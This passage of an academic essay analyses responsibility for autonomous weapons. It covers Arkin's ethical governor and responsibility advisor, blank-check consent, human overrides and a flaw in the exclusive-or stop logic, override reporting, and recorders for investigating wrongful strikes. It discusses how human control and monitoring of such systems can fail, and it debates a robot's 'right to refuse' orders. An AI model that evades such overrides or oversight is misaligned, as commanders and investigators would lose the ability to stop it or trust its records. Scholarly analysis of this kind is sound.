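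They do not endorse autonomous weapons, and they think the blank check could discourage their use. A leader who expected to be punished for a massacre would have a strong reason to make sure the weapons behaved properly. Nobody should deploy the weapons unless someone is willing to sign.

Champagne and Tonkens dismiss Arkin's responsibility advisor, which they say "misses the point". Sparrow worried about a robot that chooses its own ends and might reject its rules, and they think Arkin avoids the problem by designing a robot that cannot do this. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to solve Sparrow's puzzle exactly as he stated it, but it hardly applies to an army deciding how to use weapons that only follow rules.

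Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, raises a dilemma for the blank check. Blame is appropriate only if a person is at fault, meaning that they did something wrong without justification or excuse. A commander who launched the weapon recklessly deserves blame with or without a signature. If the commander was careful and had good reason to launch it, blame is inappropriate, and a signature cannot change that. Kiener compares this to declaring oneself worthy of hate, which does not make it fitting for others to hate the speaker.

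The second half of the dilemma seems right. Suppose a mother confesses to a robbery that her son committed. She knows what punishment to expect and accepts it freely, but she is still a scapegoat. She does not deserve the punishment, and a court that knew the truth would be wrong to convict her.

Champagne and Tonkens also rely on a comparison with medical consent, which they say transfers some responsibility to the patient. But patients who consent to surgery accept a risk to themselves. A general who signs a blank check accepts the risk of punishment, while the risk of death falls on people who have not consented.

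The first half of Kiener's dilemma needs a qualification, because a signature can create a new duty of the kind that Miller recommends, and neglecting that duty can be a fault. This is the best case for making people sign. But the document would have to state what the signer must do, and a blank check commits the signer only to taking the blame.

Kiener also considers whether the criminal law could punish a blameless commander under strict liability, which requires proof that the defendant did the prohibited thing but not that they were at fault. He thinks it is unsuitable because it normally covers less serious offenses that carry little stigma, while a conviction for killing innocent people carries a heavy stigma. Strict liability also places the burdens of a dangerous activity on those who benefit most from it, and the commander does not benefit most from the weapon.

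Kiener's own, more modest proposal is that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes simply by communicating that they intend to, much as they give permission by consenting. They can do this before or after the harm, while the blank check works only beforehand. Kiener warns that this power may have a limited effect and does not make anyone liable to blame or punishment.

On this view, typing his name into the advisor could oblige the operator to explain the launch to the families of the dead. It would also give them a particular person to question, which they might otherwise lack. But in later work Kiener argued that AI brings an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If the operator is already one of the people responsible, he would owe the families an explanation even if he hadn't typed his name, and the typed name would mainly help them find him.

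### Acceptance under orders

Military life makes free consent difficult. Champagne and Tonkens say that people forced to sign would not be liable, and that the responsibility would arguably pass to whoever forced them. They also suggest that frontline soldiers should be able to state formally whether they are willing to use the weapons and accept part of the responsibility.

But they also make the blank check a non-negotiable condition of high office. The two requirements are compatible for a president, who did not have to seek the office. They are harder to reconcile for a career officer whose promotion depends on signing, and a conscript at a console has no real choice.

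Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to launch a weapon. The sergeant asks how often it has attacked the wrong target in tests, and the lieutenant does not know but repeats the order. Arkin and colleagues point out that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders, but an order to launch a poorly tested weapon may not be clearly unlawful. The sergeant therefore risks punishment if he refuses. If he types his name to accept responsibility, his acceptance looks the same as that of an operator who was free to refuse.

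Under Arkin's procedure, a user must accept the obligations to proceed, and none of the five steps lets him record that he accepted them under protest. The sergeant's typed name is therefore good evidence that he saw the rules but poor evidence that he agreed to launch. A form like the one Champagne and Tonkens suggest, with the lieutenant's name beside the sergeant's objection, would make it much harder to put all the blame on the sergeant later.

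The blank check at least requires a signature from someone near the top, but asking for volunteers may still select the wrong people. Champagne and Tonkens expect repeated disasters to make leaders reluctant to sign. However, if a cautious general refuses because the weapon has had too few tests, the army may look for a more confident colleague who knows less.

The "moral gambit" is a stricter form of voluntary acceptance. People take this gambit when they design, develop or use an autonomous weapon knowing that it may do something nobody foresaw, hoping that it will not, and agreeing to be responsible if it does. On this view, no one can order a person to take the gambit, and it cannot come automatically with a post. This rules out both the non-negotiable part of the blank check and the sergeant's signature.

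The gambit's defenders want the resulting responsibility to be "meaningful", in the sense that the person accepts the blame or praise as a judgment of their character. That makes Kiener's dilemma more pressing. If an officer studied the evidence, took every precaution and made a reasonable decision, an unforeseeable death does not reveal a flaw in the officer's character. The better the army prepares its officers to take the gambit, the less blame they will usually deserve.

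The defenders also accept the gambit only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill. With lethal weapons, they argue, the person would be gambling with other people's lives. Combatants may have given up their right not to be killed, but on this view they did so only on the understanding that the enemy would kill them intentionally.

They are right that the signer's consent does not replace the victims', but their conclusion is too broad. An officer who fires artillery at a trench also knows that a shell may land somewhere unintended, and few people think this makes every barrage wrong. The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also hard to draw, because a weapon for destroying equipment counts as non-lethal. A commander could send one to destroy an enemy radar truck, kill the crew inside, and say that the target was the truck.

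### Signing without knowing the error rate

The defenders of the gambit are more convincing about what the signer needs to know. They want the people who decide to use a weapon to understand the technology and the place where it will operate, to receive information about its development and testing, and to weigh the risks against the benefits. Arkin's procedure gives the operator much less. It includes an explanation of how the weapon identifies targets but does not require anyone to say how often the weapon misidentifies them.

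In the earlier example of the 40 engagements in a valley, an operator using the advisor would read that the weapon must attack military vehicles and must not attack civilians. Both rules are sensible, and he could sincerely accept them without learning that there is a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful strike. The weapon hits the trailer full of farm workers because it mistakes the tractor for a military vehicle and then correctly applies the rule to attack military vehicles.

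The operator or commander's signature shows that he knew the rules, but this meets only part of the knowledge condition. An additional screen could show him the expected number of engagements, the error rate in trials, the conditions of those trials and the resulting chance of a wrongful strike. It could also list limits that would reduce the risk, such as a shorter mission. If he typed his name under a figure of 33 percent, he could not claim afterwards that he was unaware of the danger. If the same screen showed that a smaller area and fewer target types would reduce the figure to 8 percent, he would also have to explain why he rejected those limits.

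Often the weapon would have had too few trials to give a reliable figure. The screen should then show this, and a commander who was free to wait for more trials but launched anyway would be responsible for taking a risk of unknown size.

The figure might also be wrong. Suppose the test team recorded an error rate of 1 percent when its own data showed 10 percent, and the commander had no reason to doubt the team. The signed screen would then be evidence in the commander's favor because it would show what the team had told him, and investigators could turn to the team.

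## Refusals to fire and human overrides

After the operator types his name, the advisor passes the mission's constraints to the ethical governor. The governor sits between the controller, which is the software that proposes attacks, and the hardware that fires the weapon. It takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

### How the governor decides

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the procedure, which runs again whenever the controller proposes an attack:

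1. The governor converts sensor readings, mission boundaries and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside a permitted zone or close to a hospital.
2. It checks whether the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It tests the forbidding constraints. If the condition in any of them is true, it blocks the attack.
4. It tests the obligating constraints. If none of them is true, it blocks the attack.
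5. It looks for a weapon and a release position that would keep the expected harm to civilians within a set limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack has passed every test, it sets the permission-to-fire variable to true.

When the governor blocks an attack, the weapon continues its mission without firing, and the operator learns which constraint stood in the way.

In logical notation, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", the rule is:

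G = A ∧ D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

G is the governor's setting. A is true while the weapon has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility, so typing a name into the advisor is one of the conditions for firing. D is true if the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is the condition in a forbidding constraint, such as the target being near a cultural site, and each O is the condition in an obligating constraint. P is true if the search in step 5 succeeds.

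A single applicable forbidding constraint blocks the attack, however many obligating constraints apply. Adding a forbidding constraint can only make the weapon fire less often, and adding an obligating one can only make it fire more often. After a wrongful strike, investigators can start by asking who wrote the obligating constraint that applied and who left out a forbidding constraint that should have applied. After a mistaken refusal, they can ask who wrote the forbidding constraint that applied and who left out an obligating constraint that should have applied.

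The limit on civilian harm in step 5 depends on the military importance of the target, which Arkin's group rated from 1 to 5. The prototype used hypothetical limits:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It evaluates every position from which that weapon would work, discards those that would break a forbidding constraint, and picks the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is above the limit, it moves to the next most effective weapon. If no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

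### The cemetery and the taxi

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in simulation. An unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flew a fixed route, with authority to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two zones. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The fighters were inside a permitted zone, but the governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a cultural site. The group also used a version of this scenario to test the advisor.

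In the other, harder scenario, the aircraft found a convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No forbidding constraint protected the convoy, and an obligating constraint required the aircraft to attack it. The governor rejected positions from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then found one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The limit allowed a small amount of civilian harm, so the governor permitted the attack.

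The aircraft might have been able to spare the taxi as well. The prototype's invented figures gave the bomb a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire missile a 20 percent chance. The bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, compared with 20 feet for the missile. If the four missiles' outcomes were independent, firing all of them would have had about a 59 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). But the governor switches to a weaker weapon only if the stronger one would do too much harm. It had found an acceptable way to use the bomb, so it never evaluated the missiles.

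This does not fit well with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which the group wanted the software to follow. Under that principle, attackers must deliberately try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely tolerate them as a side effect. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, adds that attackers must accept the sacrifices this requires. A drop from 90 to 59 percent is a substantial sacrifice, and a commander might reasonably refuse to make it. In the scenario, however, the people who wrote the search procedure and set the limits had made that decision in advance for every taxi the aircraft might meet, and nobody made it for this taxi in particular. If the driver died, those people would have to justify their choices.

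The demonstrations show that the governor could apply its rules to facts supplied by the simulation, but not that a real aircraft could tell a taxi from a military vehicle. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that identifying targets accurately enough was beyond the state of the art in most situations. In a paper published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin estimated that such software was probably "a decade or two away" from possible use in battle.

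Arkin and colleagues have since returned to the convoy scenario in work for the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They plan to simulate many variations of such a mission and score how the weapon behaves. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use is illegal, 1 that it meets the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer, and higher scores would mean that it does better than the minimum. A letter could show that the weapon goes beyond the law, for example by following the principle of double intention. These simulations would test the weapon much better than two scenarios, provided the variations include the kinds of mistakes real sensors make.

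### Refusals after earlier mistakes

The weapon may also refuse to fire because of what happened earlier in the mission. Arkin and colleagues describe a component called the ethical adaptor, which compares the harm from each strike with the governor's forecast. If the harm is worse than expected, the adaptor adds to a running total that they call "guilt". They say the word refers only to this number and does not mean that the robot feels anything.

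It adds a(β − θ) to the total, where β is a weighted sum of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, and any civilian casualties and damage to buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed. θ is a threshold that someone sets before the mission, and a is a number between 0 and 1. As the total rises, the weapon loses the use of its most destructive munitions first. At the maximum, it cannot use any munitions until the army has reviewed the mission, though it can still do reconnaissance. In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter dropped a bomb after forecasting no civilian harm. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, which raised the total.

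The value of a is lower for more important missions. It was 0.75 in that simulation, so the same strike would have added only a third as much on a mission where a was 0.25. The weapon would therefore keep its bombs longest on the most important missions. This seems to be a mistake, because an important target may justify more harm to civilians but does not make a bad forecast more accurate. If the software predicted no deaths and two people died, its next forecast is equally suspect on any mission.

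Losing all its munitions would also prevent the weapon from making lawful strikes, such as one to save soldiers under attack. Arkin and colleagues suggest that operators might be able to lift the restriction if they explicitly take responsibility and submit to an outside review.

### When people may overrule the governor

Arkin and colleagues think a robot should refuse unlawful orders, just as a soldier should. In a survey by their laboratory, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The respondents were mostly young men from the United States and Western Europe, so the survey is weak evidence of wider opinion. The group's design also lets a person override the robot's refusal, which weakens any right to refuse.

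Arkin and colleagues defend that part of the design with Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). They take from it four attitudes to the laws of war:

- An army ignores them whenever doing so seems useful.
- It gradually stops respecting them because its cause seems so urgent.
- It obeys them whatever the consequences.
- It overrides them, but only to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

Arkin and colleagues want the robot always to obey the laws of war. They might allow an override to prevent a catastrophe, but only if humans make the decision. Walzer holds that the victims keep their rights even then, and that whoever violates those rights must therefore bear the guilt.

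Walzer's exception justifies much less than the design permits. It is for catastrophes, and he has in mind a soldier or statesman with no other choice. Arkin and colleagues say that an override should need several confirmations in the chain of command, but they would ideally take these from the operator and his immediate superior. Those two might be a sergeant and a lieutenant, who are unlikely to be in a position to judge that only a war crime can prevent a catastrophe.

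Most overrides would probably have a more ordinary reason. The governor's information might be wrong, for example if it refuses to fire on a school that has been empty for months. Or the attack might be lawful but outside the mission's rules of engagement, so that no obligating constraint applies. An operator who correctly believes the school is empty and overrides the governor breaks no law of war, and so doesn't need Walzer's argument to justify the override. The two people approving an override should therefore have to say whether they think the software is wrong, the orders are too narrow or the law should be set aside.

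The design combines the governor's setting with the override as follows:

| Row | Governor's setting | Override | Final value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | No | False | The weapon cannot fire |
| 2 | False | Yes | True | People force the weapon to fire |
| 3 | True | No | True | The weapon can fire |
| 4 | True | Yes | False | The operator stops the weapon |

A single operator can stop the weapon immediately from the console, without first reading an explanation. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this control is "like a big red button".

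Forcing the weapon to fire takes longer. The operator has to look at every forbidding constraint the attack would violate, acknowledge that he understands it, and check it off. Two authorized people must then each send a separate coded message, in the right order, and neither message may come from the weapon. Arkin and colleagues adapted this two-key rule from a U.S. safety guideline for unmanned systems. The advisor also reports the override to higher authorities.

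The difference makes sense because an attack stopped by mistake can usually be restarted, while a mistaken strike cannot be undone. Arkin and colleagues go further and say it may be "wise to omit" the power to force the weapon to fire altogether. Without this power, they write, the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

If an army keeps the power to override a refusal to fire, the operator's immediate superior is a poor choice to give the second authorization. A lieutenant who wants the strike can order the sergeant operating the weapon to authorize it, so the two authorizations may reflect only one person's judgment. An officer outside the operator's chain of command would be a better check, but might take longer to reach.

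### A stop command that could enable fire

In Arkin and colleagues' table, the final value W is the exclusive-or of the governor's permission G and the human override V (W = G ⊕ V), so W is true when exactly one of them is true. The same override signal therefore stops the weapon when the governor permits fire and enables it when the governor does not. This hazard is an inference from the table, and Arkin and colleagues do not discuss it.

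Suppose an aircraft is about to bomb a convoy when an ambulance pulls up beside it. The operator sees the ambulance and presses stop, but a fraction of a second earlier the governor has detected it too and withdrawn permission. The override reverses the permission setting, so pressing stop changes it from false back to true and allows the aircraft to bomb the ambulance.

The same thing could happen without such unlucky timing if the stop signal stays on:

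| Event | Governor's setting | Override | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convoy is alone | True | No | True |
| The operator sees the ambulance and presses stop | True | Yes | False |
| The governor detects the ambulance ten seconds later | False | Yes | True |

The two-key rule might prevent the first accident. If the software checks the governor's setting when the stop signal arrives, it will detect a request to force fire and wait for a second person. This works only if the setting does not change between the check and the calculation. The rule would not prevent the second accident unless the software repeated the check, because the stop needed only one person when the operator pressed it.

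The written description of the stop command is safer than the table. Arkin and colleagues say the operator can "set the Permission-to-Fire value to FALSE", which would have the same effect whatever the governor's setting. This would be safe only if the value stayed false, since the governor might set it back to true in its next cycle. They report no test of the override, so an engineer who built it would have to notice that the table and the description differ.

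Separate commands avoid the problem. Let S be true while a stop is in force and K be true when two authorized people have given their keys. The rule is then:

W = ¬S ∧ (G ∨ K)

The weapon can fire only if nobody has pressed stop and either the governor permits the attack or two people have approved it. Pressing stop can prevent an attack but never cause one, so anyone who sees the ambulance can press it without knowing what the governor has decided. If the army leaves out the power to force fire, the rule becomes W = ¬S ∧ G, and the weapon fires only if the governor permits the attack and nobody has pressed stop.

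This rule still needs to limit what the keys can override. Suppose two officers turn their keys to approve an attack on fighters in a cemetery, and then an ambulance arrives. K is still true, so the weapon can fire despite a new prohibition that neither officer has considered. Arkin and colleagues also describe a way for operators to remove particular constraints, which would be better. The keys could switch off only the cemetery constraint for that target, and the governor would keep testing the others and block the attack when it detected the ambulance.

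If the exclusive-or caused a death, the operator who pressed stop would have done what he should. The designers would probably be to blame, since a simple test of the stop button would have revealed the fault. But a record showing only an override followed by a strike would look just like the record of an operator who had forced the weapon to fire.

### Responsibility when the weapon fires

The clearest case is row 2, in which two people force the weapon to fire and it wrongfully kills someone. They know the particular target, they have read why the governor blocked the attack, and the weapon would not fire without them, so they meet the control and knowledge conditions much better than a commander who sends a weapon to patrol a valley. Each is fully responsible for the death, even if the second officer only countersigned. The same is true of each of the five people in Miller's example who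 push a car off a cliff together.

Arkin and colleagues hold that an override turns the robot into an extension of the person directing it, and that the operators must accept all the responsibility. That is usually close to the truth, but "all" is too strong. If the governor has wrongly blocked nine lawful attacks in a week because of a bad map, two tired officers may override a tenth, correct refusal because they assume it is wrong too. They should have checked, but whoever knew about the map and did not correct it helped to cause the mistake and deserves some of the blame. The officers might even have a full excuse if an intelligence unit had falsely assured them that the building was empty and they had no time to verify it.

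In row 3 the governor permits the attack and nobody stops it, so responsibility for a wrongful death is harder to trace. The rule's author may be at fault if he forgot to protect ambulances, the programmer if the code did not match the rule, and the test team if it hid how often the weapon misidentified vehicles. The commander answers for the risk he accepted at launch. If all of them took reasonable care, nobody may deserve blame for the death.

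The operator in row 3 also had a stop button. If he was watching the video and saw children get out of the truck, he could have prevented their deaths by pressing it, and he is to blame if he did nothing. But if he was supervising ten aircraft and had four seconds to look at this one, the button gave him very little control, and it would be unfair to blame him for not using it. The officer who assigned him ten aircraft would be more to blame.

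### Responsibility when the weapon holds fire

A weapon that does not fire can also lead to deaths. In row 4 the operator cancels an attack that the governor has permitted. Suppose he presses stop because he thinks he sees civilians near an enemy mortar, but they are the mortar's crew, who then kill three soldiers. He is responsible for the decision because he made it, but he is not to blame if the crew really did look like civilians. An army that punished him would teach other operators to hesitate before pressing stop. He would be to blame if he stopped the attack out of spite toward the soldiers or because he was not paying attention.

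Row 1 covers the earlier example of the mortars in the yard of an empty school. The governor blocks a strike, nobody overrides the refusal, and soldiers in the platoon die.

The mortar crew killed the soldiers, while the refusal to fire only allowed their deaths. Most people think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to save one, even if the result is the same. This view supports a weapon that holds fire when in doubt, because firing on a full school kills children who were in no danger from anyone else, while holding fire on an empty one leaves the soldiers in a danger that the enemy created.

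But allowing a death can still be seriously wrong. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has not killed anyone, but he is to blame because his job was to save swimmers. An army that promises a platoon air support takes on a similar duty, as does a peacekeeping force that tells villagers to gather at its base for protection. The distinction between doing and allowing explains why the army may not bomb an occupied school to save the platoon, but it does not excuse carelessness about whether the school is occupied.

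The distinction also protects the author of the rule less than it protects the operator. The operator is like a bystander who does not throw a lifebelt, while the author is more like someone who has locked it in a cabinet, because his rule stops other people from helping. Even if he had an excellent reason for the rule, he cannot claim that he merely failed to help.

The rule's author has to justify it across all the cases it covers, and the death of the platoon is only one of them. Suppose that over a whole war the rule blocks 100 attacks near buildings that the map shows as schools. In 80 cases the school is in use, and the attack would have killed two civilians. In the other 20 it is empty, and one soldier dies because of the refusal. The rule saves 160 civilians and leads to the deaths of 20 soldiers, so the author was right to include it. But if an up-to-date map would have prevented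 15 of the mistaken refusals, the person whose job was to update the map may be to blame for those 15 deaths.

The operator has to justify only what he did in this case, and he may know things that the author could not. If he had been watching the building all morning and knew that it was empty, he should have asked for an override, but he could not have forced the weapon to fire on his own. If he asked promptly and his superior did not answer, the superior has to explain the delay. If the mortars killed the soldiers before anyone could read the warnings and turn two keys, the operator is not to blame. The people who designed the procedure then have to show that its protection for civilians was worth the time it took.

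If the army leaves out the power to force the weapon to fire, as Arkin and colleagues suggest may be wise, no operator can be at fault for failing to use it. Responsibility for mistaken refusals then lies with the people who wrote the rules, supplied the map and decided to leave it out. They will sometimes have a good defence, because a platoon commander who is sure that a strike is lawful can call for a weapon under human control instead, such as artillery or a piloted aircraft. This defence fails if the autonomous weapon is the only one in range, which commanders ought to consider when they plan the mission.

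Responsibility gaps should be less common when a weapon refuses to fire than when it kills. On Himmelreich's definition, there is a gap only if a human in the machine's place would have been responsible. A gunner who held fire because his map showed a school would normally be blameless, so there is no gap if software does the same. A gap could arise if an unforeseeable fault made the software hold fire despite clear evidence that the school was a ruin, because a gunner would have no excuse for doing that.

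Armies may not treat mistaken refusals to fire and wrongful strikes equally. The soldiers who die after a refusal belong to the army that wrote the rules, and their friends will demand an explanation, while the victims of a wrongful strike may be foreigners whose names the army never learns. Armies will therefore face steady pressure to remove forbidding constraints and approve overrides more quickly, even if refusals save more people than die because of them.

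Some refusals do not involve a forbidding constraint. Arkin argues in the UNODA paper that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, because it does not need to protect itself. Arkin and colleagues add that the robot could still fire to defend soldiers, but under their rule it could do so only if an obligating constraint covered the situation.

Suppose an aircraft has orders to attack only convoys, and it passes over a militia shooting villagers. The laws of war don't protect the gunmen, but no obligating constraint applies to them, so the governor blocks a strike on them. Whoever wrote the rules of engagement is to blame if he forgot that the aircraft might come across such a shooting. He may not be to blame if he left it out on purpose, for example because the village was across a border and a strike there could have started a wider war. The operator would need two keys to override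 the governor and save the villagers, just as he would to override it and bomb a hospital.

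## Explaining and recording constraint violations

Before two people can force the weapon to fire, the advisor has to explain why the governor blocked it from firing. The operator needs this explanation immediately to decide whether to go ahead, and investigators may need a record of it months later to judge that decision.

### What the operator sees

In the design by Arkin and colleagues, the advisor displays each constraint that the attack would violate, the reason the software treats it as violated, and any expert opinion on a similar case. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the underlying law of war. In the earlier example of mortars in a school yard, the first screen might state that the target is 30 meters from a school. Further screens might show the map entry for the building and then the law that protects it.

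The advisor also warns the operator if no obligating constraint applies, which means that the attack is outside his orders.

The warnings continue when a person takes direct control of the weapon. Arkin and colleagues recommend a "two-trigger" pull, in which the operator must see a warning about any violation before firing. They think the advisor might also work with remotely piloted weapons, so a drone pilot about to bomb a funeral could get the same warning.

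A stored description can explain a rule but not why it applies to a particular target. Whoever wrote the description of the school rule did so before the mission and knew nothing about this building. To decide whether the governor is wrong, the operator needs to know that the word "school" comes from a map nobody has checked for 11 months. The constraint record has no field for the source or age of the evidence, so the advisor would have to find this information elsewhere.

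### The report to the lawyers

When two people force the weapon to fire, the advisor logs the override and immediately notifies legal counsel in the U.S. military and "International Authorities", which Arkin and colleagues do not identify. They expect an operator to think harder about breaking the laws of war if he knows that people with power over him will find out. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the message to military lawyers "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements".

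A message deters only if the operator expects someone to read it and act on it. The design names recipients but does not settle who must review each message, how soon or with what powers. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for applications built on large language models, similarly finds that the studies it reviews often call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. Few of the studies test whether oversight catches harmful outputs. An army could easily make the same mistake. If operators send 40 override reports a day and the legal office can review only 10, it will have 900 unread reports after a month, and the operators will probably notice that most of their reports go unread.

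The threat of a report could also discourage justified overrides. An operator who overrides the constraint because he knows the school is empty triggers the same message as one who does not care who is inside. If the lawyers treat every message as an accusation, the first operator may decide not to override and let the mortars keep firing.

Aviation handles this problem differently. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robot Accident Investigation* that accident investigators usually work separately from people trying to assign blame or liability. Investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety. Airlines and hospitals also often separate their safety teams from disciplinary procedures so that staff will speak openly.

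An army cannot go that far, because it may have to prosecute someone for firing on an occupied school. But it could hold two inquiries, one into safety and one into possible crimes. Both would receive the automatic record, while the safety investigators would not share anything the operator told them in confidence.

### A sample record

Arkin and colleagues do not list the contents of the override report. The invented record below concerns a strike on the mortars. Sergeant Reyes, the operator, and Lieutenant Holt, his superior, forced the weapon to fire, and the strike killed three children in the school.

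| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | Version 12; Major Osei wrote the school rule and Lind coded it | Who has to justify the rule and the code? |
| Sensor evidence | Mortar, certainty 0.96 (minimum 0.90), with six images | Did the software identify the target correctly? |
| Map evidence | School; last check by the survey office 11 months earlier | Did someone neglect the map? |
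| Governor's result, 10:41:05 | Attack blocked because the target is within 50 meters of a school | Did people fire against the software's advice? |
| Warning, 10:41:06 | 60 words about the school rule and the map entry | What could Reyes have known? |
| Acknowledgement, 10:41:10 | Reyes checked off the school rule without opening the underlying law | Did he take time to consider the warning? |
| Stated reason | "Building empty" | Did he think the software was wrong, or did he mean to set the law aside? |
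| Authorizations | Reyes, 10:41:12; Holt, 10:41:19 | Who forced the weapon to fire? |
| Release, 10:41:21 | One missile | How long did anyone have to stop it? |
| Report, 10:41:22 | Sent to the legal office, which opened it at 16:30 | Did anyone review the strike promptly? |

The times are especially useful. A 60-word warning takes 15 seconds to read at four words a second, but Reyes checked it off after four seconds. He may not have cared what it said, or he may have seen the same warning many times that week. Even a careful operator might have skimmed it with soldiers under fire. The record shows that the warning appeared on his screen, but it doesn't show why he checked it off so quickly.

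It also doesn't show whether Reyes believed what he typed. He might have watched the building all morning, relied on an intelligence officer or made it up. Investigators would have to interview him and compare his answers with the video. They would also have to ask whether Holt ordered him to give the first authorization.

Suppose they find that Reyes relied on a scout who had looked through the windows an hour earlier. They still have to decide whether that was enough to justify firing. The answer depends on how much danger soldiers may create for children in order to save a platoon. Adding more fields to the record could not settle this, because they would only describe what happened.

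The record is therefore evidence of responsibility and does not create it. If the record were destroyed, Reyes and Holt would be just as responsible, though their responsibility would be harder to prove.

### Readable rules and a clean log

The sample record can identify the constraint that blocked the attack because the governor's rules are explicit symbols that people can read. Arkin and colleagues rely on this in their reply to Matthias. Because the rules also stay fixed during a mission, investigators who know the version number can look up which ones applied at 10:41.

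Arkin and colleagues also appeal to the "closed world assumption", meaning that people can know and inspect the robot's beliefs. In logic, the phrase usually means that a system treats as false anything it cannot show to be true. That convention would make the record misleading, because the entry "near a hospital: false" could mean that a recent map shows no hospital or that nobody has mapped the district. The record needs a separate value for "unknown", and whoever writes the rules needs to decide what the weapon should do when that value appears.

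In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) propose mission orders that are easier to check. At the Naval Postgraduate School, they designed software for underwater vehicles that divides tasks the way a submarine crew does. The highest level, which corresponds to the commanding officer, chooses the next phase of the orders according to whether the last one succeeded, failed or could not continue without breaking an ethical constraint. If an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine area, for example, the vehicle either abandons the mission or refers the decision to a human commander.

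A specialist with no programming skills can read these orders, and people can test every path through them before translating them for the robot. If a mission has five phases and each can end in three ways, there are at most 3⁵, or 243, combinations to test. Brutzman and colleagues argue that the specialist who approves the orders can then reasonably accept legal accountability for any errors in them.

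However, the highest level has no direct access to the sensors and relies on lower-level software to report whether a phase has succeeded. If that software misclassifies a fishing trawler as an enemy vessel, the vehicle will pursue it even if the orders are correct in all 243 combinations. Brutzman and colleagues consider such risks small underwater, where there is little civilian activity.

The same weakness is more dangerous on land. Suppose a neural network mistakes a civilian truck carrying pipes for a rocket launcher. An obligating constraint covers launchers and no forbidding constraint applies, so the governor permits the attack. Nobody has to override anything, so the advisor gives no warning and sends no message to the lawyers. The log contains no violation, and its only error is that it identifies the truck as a launcher.

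Investigators cannot tell from a logged certainty of 0.97 how likely an identification was to be wrong, because that also depends on how common launchers were in the area. Suppose a network correctly labels 97 percent of launchers and 97 percent of trucks. If the area contains 100 trucks and one launcher, the network will label about three trucks and probably the one launcher as launchers, so about three quarters of the vehicles it labels as launchers will be trucks. To judge the decision to use the weapon there, investigators need the test results and an estimate of the local traffic.

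The people most likely to be at fault are those who chose the training images, set the minimum certainty or sent the weapon to an area full of trucks. The log records none of these decisions, so an army could easily present the clean log as proof that nobody was at fault.

### Explaining what the network did

If the aircraft saved its images, investigators could at least see the pipes. They could also run the same version of the network on the images to check that it gives the same result. Finding out why it gives that result is harder, because the network has no readable rule that defines a launcher.

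One common method produces a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that seem to have affected the result most. Suppose it highlights the pipes. This is plausible because pipes look like rocket tubes, but investigators should test it by editing the pipes out of the image. If the network still classifies the truck as a launcher, the pipes were not essential, and the network may have responded mainly to something else, such as the dirt road under the truck. Even this test is imperfect, because the edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, which could itself change the network's output.

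In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. They ask whether a system such as a neural network is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the behavior that emerges from them. They also warn that an explanation the system generates is an interpretation of events and may introduce its own errors.

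A correct explanation would help engineers fix the network. It might also lead investigators to the team that left trucks with pipes out of the training images, but it would not show whether the team should have thought to include them.

### The ethical black box

Researchers in civilian robotics have specified what a machine should record in much more detail than Arkin's group did. Winfield and Jirotka, in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the box should also record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator can discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. Such a record would explain a mistaken refusal near a school but not the strike on the truck, in which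 the governor reasoned correctly from a false identification.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The box must contain the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. This tells investigators whom to contact, but it does not show that this person is to blame for any particular accident. The standard makes recording the robot's decisions and the reasons for them optional, but a weapon's recorder should include both.

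Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues note that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" The responsibility advisor has to affect the weapon, because it prevents an operator from forcing the weapon to fire without acknowledging the warnings. A weapon would therefore need a separate recorder that receives copies of what the advisor does.

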